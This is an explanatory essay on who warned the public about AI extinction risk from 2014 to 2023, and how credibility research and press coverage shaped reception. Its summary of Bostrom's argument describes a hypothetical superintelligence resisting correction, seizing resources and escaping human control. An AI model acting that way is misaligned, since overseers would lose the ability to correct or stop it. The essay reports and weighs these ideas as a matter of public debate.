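# From celebrity warners to scientist warners: who warned the public about AI risk, 2014 to 2023

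## The claim, the two groups of messengers, and what makes a source credible

AI extinction risk is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control and cause human extinction or a comparable, irreversible catastrophe. Many writers call it existential risk from AI. The claim has reached the general public in two waves. In 2014 and 2015, the best-known people making it were the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates. In 2023, they were Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other leading researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Hinton and Bengio had helped create deep learning, the type of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks and underlies today's leading AI systems.

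Critics of the first wave argued that its messengers didn't work on AI, so their warnings deserved little weight. This outsider objection plainly doesn't apply to Hinton or Bengio, and people took the second wave more seriously. The change of messengers is the obvious explanation, but ChatGPT might explain this just as well. OpenAI released it in November 2022, so by the spring of 2023 anyone could try a capable AI system at home.

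### The claim in outline

The version of the argument that Musk and Gates recommended to the public comes from *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, sets out its reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. Machines may one day greatly exceed human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Bostrom's word for such a system is superintelligence. Software has advantages that brains lack: its owners can copy it, edit it and give it more memory. Bostrom thought human-level machine intelligence had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of this century.
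2. Intelligence doesn't bring good goals with it. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A machine as clever as Einstein could want nothing except to count blades of grass.
3. Very different final goals call for similar means. Whatever an agent wants, it will usually do better if it stays in existence, keeps its goals as they are, gets smarter and acquires resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
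4. So a superintelligence whose goals differ from ours, even slightly, has reason to resist correction and to take things that people need. If it's capable enough, people can't stop it.

An AI could cause this harm without malice if, like the genie in the bottle, it did exactly what people asked for even when that wasn't what they wanted. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example of an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" that seals everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which eventually uses every atom in reach, including those in our bodies.

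If AI improves slowly and many groups keep pace with one another, people have time to notice and fix mistakes. Bostrom modelled the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as "optimization power" (the effort going into improving it) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard further improvement is). At some point the system may do most of the work of improving itself. Optimization power then grows along with the system, and unless recalcitrance grows just as fast, progress speeds up sharply. One project could then pull so far ahead of the others that it gets its way worldwide.

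This was the most disputed part of the book, and Brundage thought Bostrom had not settled it. The economist Robin Hanson replied that intelligence is a collection of many separate mental tools, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to get ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that putting more money into a technology reliably speeds it up, which weakens Bostrom's case that more effort would bring faster progress. Yoshua Bengio, who by 2023 was one of the most prominent people warning about AI risk, also had doubts in early 2015. He suggested that AI might hit a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity, and that computers might end up about as smart as people, only with quicker access to more knowledge. He added that nobody knew enough to offer more than "informed guesses".

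Others objected that the risk depended on too many things all happening. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, a 2017 Scientific American column, the sceptic Michael Shermer quoted the engineer Alan Winfield, who listed the conditions: we build human-level AI, it comes to understand its own workings, it then makes itself superintelligent, it starts consuming resources, and we fail to pull the plug. Winfield concluded that the risk was "not impossible" but improbable. Each added condition lowers the overall probability, but the list doesn't show how low that probability is, and even a small chance of extinction could justify paying some people to study the problem.

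In *A Difficult Topic*, a short statement for the website Edge, Bostrom (2015) wrote that machines were currently very bad at thinking outside narrow domains, that there was little information about when superintelligence would arrive, and that it could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen. He asked for more talent and money for the tiny research field working on how to control such systems. Brundage complained that many newspaper rebuttals pointed to the weakness of existing AI and missed the argument of Bostrom's book, which was that the control problem is hard enough that work on it should start decades early.

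### Two groups of messengers

A messenger, as the word is used here, is the person or group to whom the public attributes a warning, whether or not they were its main author. The main public events were these:

- May 2014: Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek publish an article in *The Independent* warning against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction.
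- Summer 2014: Bostrom's book comes out. Musk recommends it on Twitter and calls AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".
- December 2014: Hawking tells the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".
- January 2015: AI researchers and public figures sign an open letter on keeping AI safe and beneficial. Gates says that he too is concerned about superintelligence.
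- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: More than a thousand people call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- Early May 2023: News breaks that Hinton has left Google, and he begins to warn in public about the technology.
- 30 May 2023: Hundreds of academics and executives sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, which puts extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

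(A separate letter of July 2015, which Hawking also signed, asked for a ban on autonomous weapons. Press accounts sometimes run it together with the others, but its subject was an arms race, and loss of control to a superintelligence was not the issue.)

The labels "celebrity" and "scientist" are both loose, though this change is commonly described as a move from one to the other. Hawking was a scientist, and Wilczek has a Nobel Prize in physics. Russell co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard AI textbook, so at least one AI expert was warning the public from the start. Musk signed open letters in both waves. The signatories of May 2023 included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had products to sell.

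The clearer distinction is between people known for building machine learning systems and people known for something else. Hinton and Bengio belong to the first group. Hawking, known to the public for his work on black holes, and Musk, known for cars and rockets, belong to the second. Russell fits neither group neatly, since he had spent his career in AI but most newspaper readers had never heard of him.

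Press coverage of AI and existential risk began to grow years before ChatGPT and the 2023 warnings from Hinton and others, so neither can account for all of the growth. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database for English-language articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found over 2,000 since 2005, with a real upturn from around 2017, which she attributed to advances in machine learning and growing ethical worries about algorithms. This is a rough measure, because an article mocking the idea counts the same as one endorsing it.

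### What a byline does to an argument

Source credibility is how much an audience believes a claim because of who makes it. Psychologists usually divide it into perceived expertise (whether the audience thinks the source knows the subject) and perceived trustworthiness (whether the audience thinks the source would tell the truth).

In the classic experiment, described in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students in a Yale history class a booklet of four short articles on current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Each article ended with the name of its supposed source, and the text was the same whichever source was named. For the submarine article, half the booklets named J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and the rest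 named *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. About 94 percent of the students rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1 percent for *Pravda*. Students gave their opinions five days before the reading, in what looked like an unrelated survey, then again right after it and four weeks later. Sixty-one students attended all three sessions, for a total of 244 readings of an article, half with a trusted source named and half with a distrusted one.

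| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled right after reading, out of 4 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Net opinion change right after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Further change over the next four weeks | −10.7 points | +7.4 points |

"Net" is the share of readings after which a student moved towards the article's position, minus the share after which a student moved away from it. Attributing the same article to a trusted source more than tripled this net share, although students learned the facts equally well from trusted and distrusted sources. Hovland and Weiss described the distrustful reader's attitude as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it".

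Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Adding the rows gives a net change of about 12 percent for trusted sources and 14 percent for distrusted ones. This delayed gain for a distrusted source is called the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss favoured the explanation that readers remember the content but stop connecting it with its source, so their reason for rejecting it fades.

Results for individual topics varied widely around these averages. The net change was 36 percent for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. On the future of cinemas, a movie-gossip columnist whom few students trusted did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine (16.7 percent against 12.9). These single-topic results are uncertain because each cell had only around 30 readings. Whether students judged a conclusion justified depended about as much on their prior opinion as on the named source. Students who already agreed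 with an article judged its conclusion justified in 72 percent of readings with a trusted name and 51 percent with a distrusted one. Among those who disagreed or had no opinion, the figures were 50 and 37 percent.

This finding probably applies only partly to Hawking and Hinton. The 1951 comparison between Oppenheimer and *Pravda* involved a very wide gap in credibility, and Hawking was far more credible than *Pravda*. The two sources also differed in both expertise and trustworthiness, so the comparison can't separate their effects. As Hovland and Weiss pointed out, the experiment had no neutral condition, so it can't show whether a good name adds belief or a bad one reduces it. Likewise, the scientists who warned about AI in 2023 may have given the claim new weight, or they may only have removed an excuse for ignoring it. The students also had to read the articles they were given. Outside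 a classroom, a famous name helps determine whether people read an article at all, and this gave Hawking and Musk a large advantage over almost any computer scientist.

The sleeper effect, in which a message sinks in once people forget who sent it, may not have helped the first wave. Hovland and Weiss expected no such effect when a speaker and a position are so closely tied that thinking of one brings the other to mind, and Musk and dangerous AI may be such a pairing.

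Audiences also rely on the messenger more in some conditions than in others. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message*, had students read a message from a likable or an unlikable person who offered either two arguments or six. Students who expected to discuss the same topic later were swayed by the number of arguments but not by the person's likability. Those who expected to discuss a different topic were swayed by likability but not by the number of arguments. The study tested likability rather than expertise, so it applies only loosely to warnings about AI, but it suggests that the messenger may matter most while a subject seems remote, as AI did to most people in 2014, and less once people have a stake in it.

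### Speaking against one's interest

People judge a speaker's credibility by motive as well as expertise. They tend to believe a claim more readily when it is a statement against interest, meaning that making it harms the speaker in some way.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested a closely related idea in 1978, in an experiment described in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978). Students read about a small town in the American West whose main company was polluting the river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. Some students learned that he had earlier ties to industry, and others that he had ties to environmental groups. The experimenters also varied his audience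 between company workers and a crowd of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

The speech persuaded more students when it went against what they had been led to expect. When the candidate's message matched his background, they thought he was sincere but that his past had skewed his view of the facts. When it matched his audience, they thought he was saying what the crowd wanted to hear. When neither explanation was available, the most likely remaining reason for his position was that the facts supported it.

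A deep learning pioneer who warns about deep learning resembles the industry lawyer who argues for protecting the river. Hawking and Gates had less to lose by warning about AI, so this effect would add less to their credibility. Wood gives two reasons for caution, however. Some earlier studies of the same kind had not found the expected result. She also predicted that if a position is very far from what the audience already believes, people will attribute it to bias, whoever the speaker is. For most audiences, the claim that AI could cause human extinction is such a position.

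### When an outsider's opinion deserves less weight

All of this describes what audiences do, but the outsider objection depends on whether they are right to do it. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, defines an epistemic trespasser as someone with expertise in one field who passes judgement in another where they lack competence. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Researchers tested this and found no such benefit.

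Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, and an expert as someone with enough relevant evidence to answer them and enough skill to interpret that evidence. By this definition, Hawking's knowledge of physics did not make him an expert on AI. Ballantyne calls questions that belong to several fields hybridized questions. One of his examples is what killed the dinosaurs, which takes geology, palaeontology, climatology and other fields to answer. Whether AI could cause human extinction seems to be a hybridized question too. It depends on how learning systems work, how companies and governments behave, how an economy would absorb such machines, and what it means for a machine to have a goal. Hinton and Bengio knew how to train neural networks, which answers part of the question, but they could be trespassing on the rest, as could the AI researchers who dismissed the risk.

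Ballantyne also distinguishes looking into a question outside one's field, which he thinks is often fine, from holding confident opinions about it. By that standard, someone who asks for more research is easier to defend than someone who forecasts doom or rules it out. Levy and Varley add in *Mind the guardrails* that a trespasser with relevant skills and evidence must also know whom to defer to, and how. That was hard to do on AI in 2015, because the people who most deserved deference disagreed.

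The record from 2014 to 2023 allows a rougher version of the test Hovland and Weiss ran on their students, which examined what changes when a different messenger makes roughly the same claim. It is rougher because nobody could give the public two copies of the same warning, one signed by Hawking and one by Hinton, and compare the results. The two waves of warnings also came eight years apart, and ChatGPT was released between them.

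## The 2014 Hawking article and the January 2015 open letter

The nearest thing to such a pair appeared in the spring of 2014, when two news outlets published almost the same article, by the same four people, under different headlines. Both versions carried all four names, so they don't test one messenger against another, but they do show something about what happens when editors emphasize the most famous name. When an open letter on AI research followed eight months later, reporters had dozens of AI researchers to choose from but mostly led with Hawking and Musk.

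### One article, two headlines

On 19 April 2014, the Huffington Post published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek. The article used the film *Transcendence* as its starting point, in which Johnny Depp plays an AI professor whose uploaded mind threatens to take over the world.

Hawking and his co-authors told readers not to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that self-driving cars and Siri would probably look minor beside what the coming decades would bring, and that the benefits might include an end to war, disease and poverty. The nearest risks they described were weapons that choose their own targets, followed by economic upheaval. Further ahead, machines with superhuman intelligence might keep improving their own design. They argued that no law of physics rules out arrangements of particles that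 compute better than a human brain. In their view, the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether it can be controlled at all.

In the 2014 article, Hawking and his co-authors imagined a superior alien civilisation sending a message that it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that we would hardly reply that we'll leave the lights on, but that people were treating AI in more or less that way. They gave no date or probability. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem.

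The Independent printed nearly the same text on 1 May. Its editors put Hawking's name at the front of the headline, presented the rest as a quotation from him ("are we taking AI seriously enough?") and illustrated the piece with his photograph. A blogger's copy of the earlier version, *Beware of Super Machines* (2014), makes it possible to compare the wording:

| | Huffington Post, 19 April | The Independent, 1 May |
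|---|---|---|
| Name in the headline | None | Hawking |
| Authors credited | All four, Hawking first | All four, Hawking first |
| The film | "debuts this weekend" | "playing in cinemas" |
| Dismissing the idea could be | "our worst mistake ever" | "our worst mistake in history" |
| Who does the research | "small non-profit institutes" | "non-profit institutes" |

The first printing seems to have drawn little attention. James Hamblin, who wrote about both printings in *The Atlantic* that May, guessed that the piece ran again because so few people had noticed it. Those who did notice it often already followed the subject. One commenter on a web forum roughly reversed the newspaper's ranking of the authors, startled to see Russell's name and giving little weight to the physicists, who were outside their field.

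The second printing spread much further. The science site io9 ran a report headed "Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'". The quotation came from the newspaper version, since the Huffington Post text had "ever" instead of "in history". The meaning had already changed, because the headline presented AI itself as the possible mistake, while in the article the possible mistake was dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction.

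Klee tried to calm the reaction in a Daily Dot piece, *Stephen Hawking did not just predict the end of civilization*. He called the article a "measured column", named the other three authors, and pointed out that they wanted more attention to long-term outcomes and hadn't asked anyone to stop AI research. But his headline also mentioned only Hawking. The trade site Electronic Design mentioned the coauthors in its headline, *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*. The blogger who kept the Huffington Post text reposted it on 21 May under a new title that added Hawking's name but misspelt it.

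Moving Hawking's name into the headline probably helped the second version get more attention, but other things changed too. The second outlet was a British national newspaper, and by 1 May the film was showing in British cinemas. Some readers had already seen the article, which may also have helped the second printing. And "worst mistake in history" makes a slightly better headline than "worst mistake ever". The first version had a sober headline, but Hawking's name was still visible because he was listed first among the authors. The blogger who copied the piece on 22 April remarked on how unusual it was to see him co-write an opinion article. There are no readership figures for the two versions, so the size of the difference is unknown.

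Institutions with ties to the authors differed in which names they featured. An MIT News press clipping described the Huffington Post article as co-authored by Tegmark, an MIT professor, and did not mention Hawking. A University of Cambridge notice (2014) listed Hawking, Tegmark and Russell first because all three advised its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the institutes the article praised.

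### Whose words they were

Some of the words that the public attributed to Hawking were Russell's. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell recalls that he first tried out his ideas in public in November 2013, in a talk to a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London. He listed five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity, including a visit from superior aliens and the invention of superintelligent AI, and argued that AI would be the biggest. He asked the audience to imagine that the aliens had announced they would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He told them that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last.

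The line about the biggest event, the phrase "perhaps the last" and the reference to aliens all appeared in the article five months later. Russell says explicitly that the sentence about the biggest event came from his talk. He gave this account years later, but it is specific and he had little reason to invent it.

Tegmark may have done much of the rest. A Swedish mathematician who blogged about the article at the time guessed that Tegmark had started the project and written the text, because an earlier piece of his was so similar in content and style. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, an essay for Edge the following January, Tegmark (2015) argued that no law of physics prevents us from building "even more intelligent quark blobs" than our own brains, warned against dismissing the possibility as "mere science fiction", and wrote that thinking machines could be the best or worst thing ever to happen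 to humankind. All three points appear in the 2014 article, two of them in nearly the same words. This suggests that Tegmark wrote those passages, though co-authors often repeat shared points in their own later work.

Attributing the text to Hawking did not misrepresent his opinion, since he put his name to it and soon said much the same on his own. But readers who saw only the newspaper's headline and photograph could not have known that an AI researcher held the opinion too. Russell writes that by 2010 many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but that they were mostly outsiders. With the article, he publicly committed himself to the view that his own field posed a potential risk to his own species, which is close to a statement against interest.

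### The BBC interview

In December 2014 Hawking, speaking for himself, gave the most famous warning of the first wave in an interview with the BBC's technology correspondent, Rory Cellan-Jones. The interview covered several subjects, and BBC's *Stephen Hawking: Full interview with Rory Cellan-Jones* lists his new communication system, designed by Intel, first among them. Cellan-Jones wrote in a follow-up article, BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?*, that he had asked about AI because machine learning experts at the British firm Swiftkey had helped upgrade that system. Hawking found their software helpful. It learned from his past word use to predict what he would type next, much as a phone does, according to The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?*

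In an interview that aired on 2 December, Hawking first said that existing primitive forms of AI "have proved very useful", Rappler reported. But he thought that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human ...". Once people had built it, he said, it would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete.

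The sentence that reporters took from the interview is a shorter, starker version of the article's argument. The article said that creating AI might be the last event in human history "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", and the sentence has no such clause. It also has one speaker instead of four, and it fits in a headline. The Register (2014) ran the headline "RISE of the MACHINES could DESTROY HUMANITY", and Rappler's report compared the scenario to the *Terminator* films. The sentence got shorter as it spread. In the second half of 2015, Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* quoted it without "I think", "the development of" or the remark about useful AI.

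Cellan-Jones also asked Swiftkey's co-founder Ben Medlock about the warning. Medlock, a computer scientist with a doctorate in how software can understand nuance in language, said that people working in AI should welcome Hawking's intervention because they had a responsibility to think about all the consequences. But he thought that AI researchers had a long history of over-optimism, and that anyone claiming full AI was imminent deserved "a big pinch of salt". The two views are compatible, since in the passages that news reports quoted, Hawking described what might follow if people built full AI but didn't say when that would happen.

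### What the open letter asked for

Tegmark and several others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 to work on risks from powerful technologies. It later organised the March 2023 letter asking for a pause. On 2 January 2015, about 70 researchers gathered in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for the institute's three-day conference on AI safety. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the institute invited no reporters because it wanted people to speak candidly, and it wouldn't release a full list of attendees afterwards. Attendees saw an open letter, which the institute made public on 11 January.

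The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild and doesn't ask anyone to slow down or stop developing AI. Most of it describes progress in speech recognition, translation and similar tasks, and explains why even small improvements are now worth large sums of money. The signatories recommend more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", which they explain as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They call this research important and timely, and say it should draw on economics, law and philosophy as well as computer science.

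The letter's only reference to possible harm is the phrase "potential pitfalls". The words "risk", "danger", "safety", "superintelligence" and "extinction" don't occur in it. One passage, taken almost word for word from the article of the previous spring, says that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, and that nobody can predict what people might achieve when AI magnifies that intelligence. In the article, the next lines say that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. The letter omits those lines and moves on to the pitfalls.

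A twelve-page research agenda came with the letter, and it was more explicit. Much of it concerned problems that were already close, such as how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of a serious accident against a large chance of a minor one, who is to blame when an autonomous weapon goes wrong, and what to do about privacy and lost jobs. It divided the technical work into four kinds:

- Verification: checking that engineers have built a system correctly, according to its specification.
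- Validity: checking that the specification was the right one, so that a correctly built system doesn't do something unwanted.
- Security: keeping attackers from tampering with the system.
- Control: making sure that people can still correct a system that turns out to be wrong.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the longer document released with the letter, also covers AI extinction risk. Its last pages discuss the concern of Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, that people might one day lose control of superintelligent systems that don't act as humans wish, and what research would help to understand and address this. A reporter who read both documents could fairly have mentioned extinction risk as a research question, but not as the letter's main message.

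### Who signed

The institute's page for the letter lists its prominent signatories, including all those most important to the events of 2023. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Google signed, as did Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory. The three had pioneered deep learning together. Demis Hassabis signed with his two co-founders of DeepMind, the AI company that Google had bought in 2014. Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, also signed. The institute lists Russell first, LeCun, Hinton and Bengio eleventh to thirteenth, Musk thirty-seventh and Hawking forty-sixth.

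The page is dated 28 October 2015, by which time thousands had signed, and it doesn't show who signed when. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice the Cambridge centre posted on the day of release, lists over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. It names Russell, Horvitz, the DeepMind founders and Tom Dietterich, the president of the main American association for AI research, but not Hinton, Bengio or LeCun. In a forum thread, *Research priorities for artificial intelligence*, one commenter's list of prestigious signatories also leaves the three out, while another commenter is impressed that the institute "managed to get" them. Reporters could have named Russell, Horvitz and Hassabis on 12 January, but Hinton, Bengio and LeCun may well have signed after the first headlines appeared.

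At a Canadian AI conference in 2014, the second commenter asked Bengio what he thought about the ethics of machine learning. Bengio responded by asking whether he was talking to a reporter. This is only an anecdote, but it fits with some researchers' reluctance to be the public face of the subject.

Signing the letter also did not necessarily mean fearing superintelligence. Tegmark had circulated it to find common ground between people who considered superintelligence a serious threat to humanity and people such as Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who felt that one-sided coverage was giving their field a bad name. Both groups could agree that AI should do what people want. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter and the agenda, told Popular Science that it was meant to calm the hysteria in the press and draw attention to nearer-term problems,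 such as a mortgage lender's system that digs too far into applicants' data. He said a takeover by superintelligence was one thing you could worry about, "but it's not that big of a worry for us", and thought the question needed "a few people" to work on it.

In 2015, Bengio was more worried about the warnings than about AI itself. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (Popular Science, March 2015), he said that "crazy people" who believed "these claims of extreme danger to humanity" might target researchers like him. His signature on the open letter is good evidence that he thought research on beneficial AI was worthwhile, but it is no evidence that he already believed what he said in 2023. The same is true of Hinton and LeCun, because signing such a mild letter reveals very little about their views on extinction. The list of signatories therefore doesn't show that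 the leaders of deep learning were already warning the public in 2015.

### How the letter became a warning from Hawking and Musk

On the institute's site, Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) attributed the letter to "top AI researchers from industry and academia". Musk likewise told his Twitter followers that the "World's top artificial intelligence developers" had signed it. Latin Post quoted his tweet but reported in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Warn of Artificial Intelligence Dangers* (2015) that he and Hawking had issued the letter themselves.

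Some coverage of the open letter misrepresented who was speaking, what they had said, or both. The CNET reporter Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, correctly credited AI experts but made their message much too dramatic. His opening sentence described a "sociopathic supercomputer" that could enslave mankind, though he put it decades away. ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* was faithful to the letter's wording but named only Hawking, who wasn't an AI researcher. Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal* (2015) made both mistakes. Its full headline gave the purpose of the deal as "to keep AI from ending humanity", and its picture showed the Terminator.

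Some coverage was better. *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dregs* (Griffin, 2015), in *The Independent*, correctly described the request as one for research, and its subheading mentioned the staff of Google, DeepMind and Vicarious, another AI company. But it still ran a picture of Hawking beside out-of-control computers from the film *I, Robot*. The most sober headline was *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), on the science news site Phys.org. But that article named Hawking, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Musk first, then referred to the AI researchers as unnamed "top minds" from universities and companies.

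Tegmark complained in his Edge essay that within a day the media had described the letter as "apocalyptic" and as "warning of a robot uprising". He wrote that many journalists seemed incapable of writing about AI without a picture of a robot with a gun. Viktoriya Krakovna, another founder of the institute, told Popular Science that the coverage alarmed her because the organisers had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people.

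Popular Science criticised the coverage even more harshly. Its writer singled out stories by CNET and the BBC, which had told readers that experts were pledging to rein in AI research, and pointed out that neither quoted anyone who had helped to write the letter. The stories plausibly relied on Hawking and Musk because their quotations were quick to find and needed no new interview. Hawking's BBC interview was only six weeks old. The examples don't support the writer's further charge that journalists were lying to their readers. Within days, after Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, the writer added a note admitting that he had underplayed how much the institute wanted to act on superintelligence.

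The organisers were partly responsible for the headlines. Hawking and Musk were both scientific advisers to the institute, as the Scientific American column noted, and Tegmark had just co-written a widely read article with Hawking. An organisation with such famous advisers can expect reporters to notice them. The institute also benefited from the attention. The columnist was used to disappointing robots and clearly took up the subject because of the names. It was one thing for an easily spooked public to mistrust AI, he wrote, "But Gates, Hawking and Musk?" He then gave most of the column to Tegmark, who explained in a popular magazine why a machine that obeys instructions exactly can still go wrong.

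Fame brought the argument to people who would never have read a research agenda, but it also gave the public a false idea of who was making it. Russell had written some of the best lines in the 2014 article, and many AI researchers had signed the letter, but people who read only the headlines would mostly have seen the names of Hawking and Musk. This also affected how other researchers responded. Littman (2015), an AI researcher at Brown University, replied that machines enslaving the human race were a science fiction trope that would probably never come true. His essay began with the "harrowing headlines" that the letter had produced, and it introduced the signatories as "high-profile scientists and entrepreneurs" without indicating that many of them worked in his own field.

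The headlines also made it easy to object that the warnings came from outsiders. Popular Science complained that stories kept quoting "the same non-AI researchers", meaning Musk and Hawking. This was a fair criticism of the coverage, but it didn't answer the letter, whose first listed signatory had co-written the standard textbook on AI.

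## Musk, Gates and the objection that they were not AI researchers

That complaint about "non-AI researchers" became the standard reply to the first wave of warnings, and people were still making it in 2018. It was easy to make against Musk and Gates because neither had argued for his view at length. Musk's best-known warnings are two tweets and an answer to an audience question, and Gates's is five sentences on Reddit.

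### Two tweets, a demon and a donation

On 3 August 2014 Musk tweeted that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was worth reading, that people needed to be "super careful" with AI, and that it was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) also reproduced a gloomier tweet from the same day. In it, Musk hoped that "we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but thought it "increasingly probable" that we are, without saying how probable or why. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

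Thousands of people retweeted or favourited the first tweet. *Elon Musk*, a Christian Science Monitor news report on the tweet, conceded that such comments were easy to dismiss as overdramatic, but treated Musk's prominence as a reason to take them seriously. Critics soon attacked this reasoning.

On 24 October 2014, Musk took questions at a centennial event for MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) helps establish the date. *Elon Musk interviewed at MIT AeroAstro Centennial event* (Payne, 2014) reports that most questions were about space travel, but one person asked about AI. Musk guessed that it was probably our biggest existential threat. CSER, the Cambridge centre whose advisory board he had joined a few months earlier, published his answer at length. He was increasingly inclined to think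 there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, to make sure "we don't do something very foolish". He then said that "with artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon", and compared AI developers to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon.

When the BBC and *Fortune* quoted Musk early the next year, they included the demon but not his remark about regulation. The image was also a poor summary of the book he had recommended, because a demon wants to do harm and Bostrom's paperclip machine has no ill will towards anyone. Critics could also easily reply that demons aren't real.

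On 15 January 2015, four days after publishing its open letter, the Future of Life Institute announced that Musk was giving it $10 million. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reproduced the announcement, which quoted Musk as saying that leading AI researchers considered AI safety important and adding, "I agree with them". According to CSER (2015), most of the money was for technical AI research, with the rest for work in fields such as economics, law and ethics, and anyone in the world could apply. By July, 37 research groups had received a total of $7 million from the programme (Fortune, 2015).

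On this occasion Musk acted as a sensible outsider should, by citing the experts and paying for more research. But he cited them in support of a stronger view than they had signed, since their letter was mild and did not compare AI with nuclear weapons.

### Gates against Microsoft's research chief

Gates voiced his concern on 28 January 2015, the date of Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI*. During a question-and-answer session on Reddit, a user asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet activity could protect people from it. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* gives his full reply, which did not address encryption. He said he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to do a lot of jobs at first without being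 superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. He thought they would be intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades after that. He agreed with Musk and some others, and did not understand why some people weren't concerned.

Unlike Musk's remarks, this answer had a rough timescale, and the timescale was long. A critic who replied that superintelligence wasn't close was therefore not contradicting Gates. (He later became less worried. In July 2023, two months after Hinton began to warn the public, Pringle (2023), in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons*, described him as dismissing fears that AI could destroy humanity.)

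In the same week, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research appeared to give the opposite answer. In a video marking his prize from the main American association for AI research, he raised the long-term concern that some AI systems might escape human control, but said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* contrasted his view with the warnings from Hawking and Musk. The headline of HuffPost UK's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat* added that Gates said it was one.

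Horvitz, Microsoft's leading AI scientist, had contradicted Gates, but their views were closer than the headlines suggested. Horvitz was optimistic because he thought that "we will be very proactive in terms of how we field AI systems". His forecast assumed that people would take precautions, as the January letter he had signed asked them to.

### "None of them are AI researchers"

Within days, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) made the outsider objection in full. Its writer, Erik Sofge, welcomed Gates to "the A.I. panic of 2015" but allowed that Gates, Hawking and Musk were very clever and might know something he didn't. He therefore asked people who worked on machine learning, whom he said he had chosen for their research history and professional experience, regardless of opinions they had already published. He concluded that "genuine A.I.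 researchers", people who struggle to make systems work at all, were not worried that superintelligence would take them by surprise.

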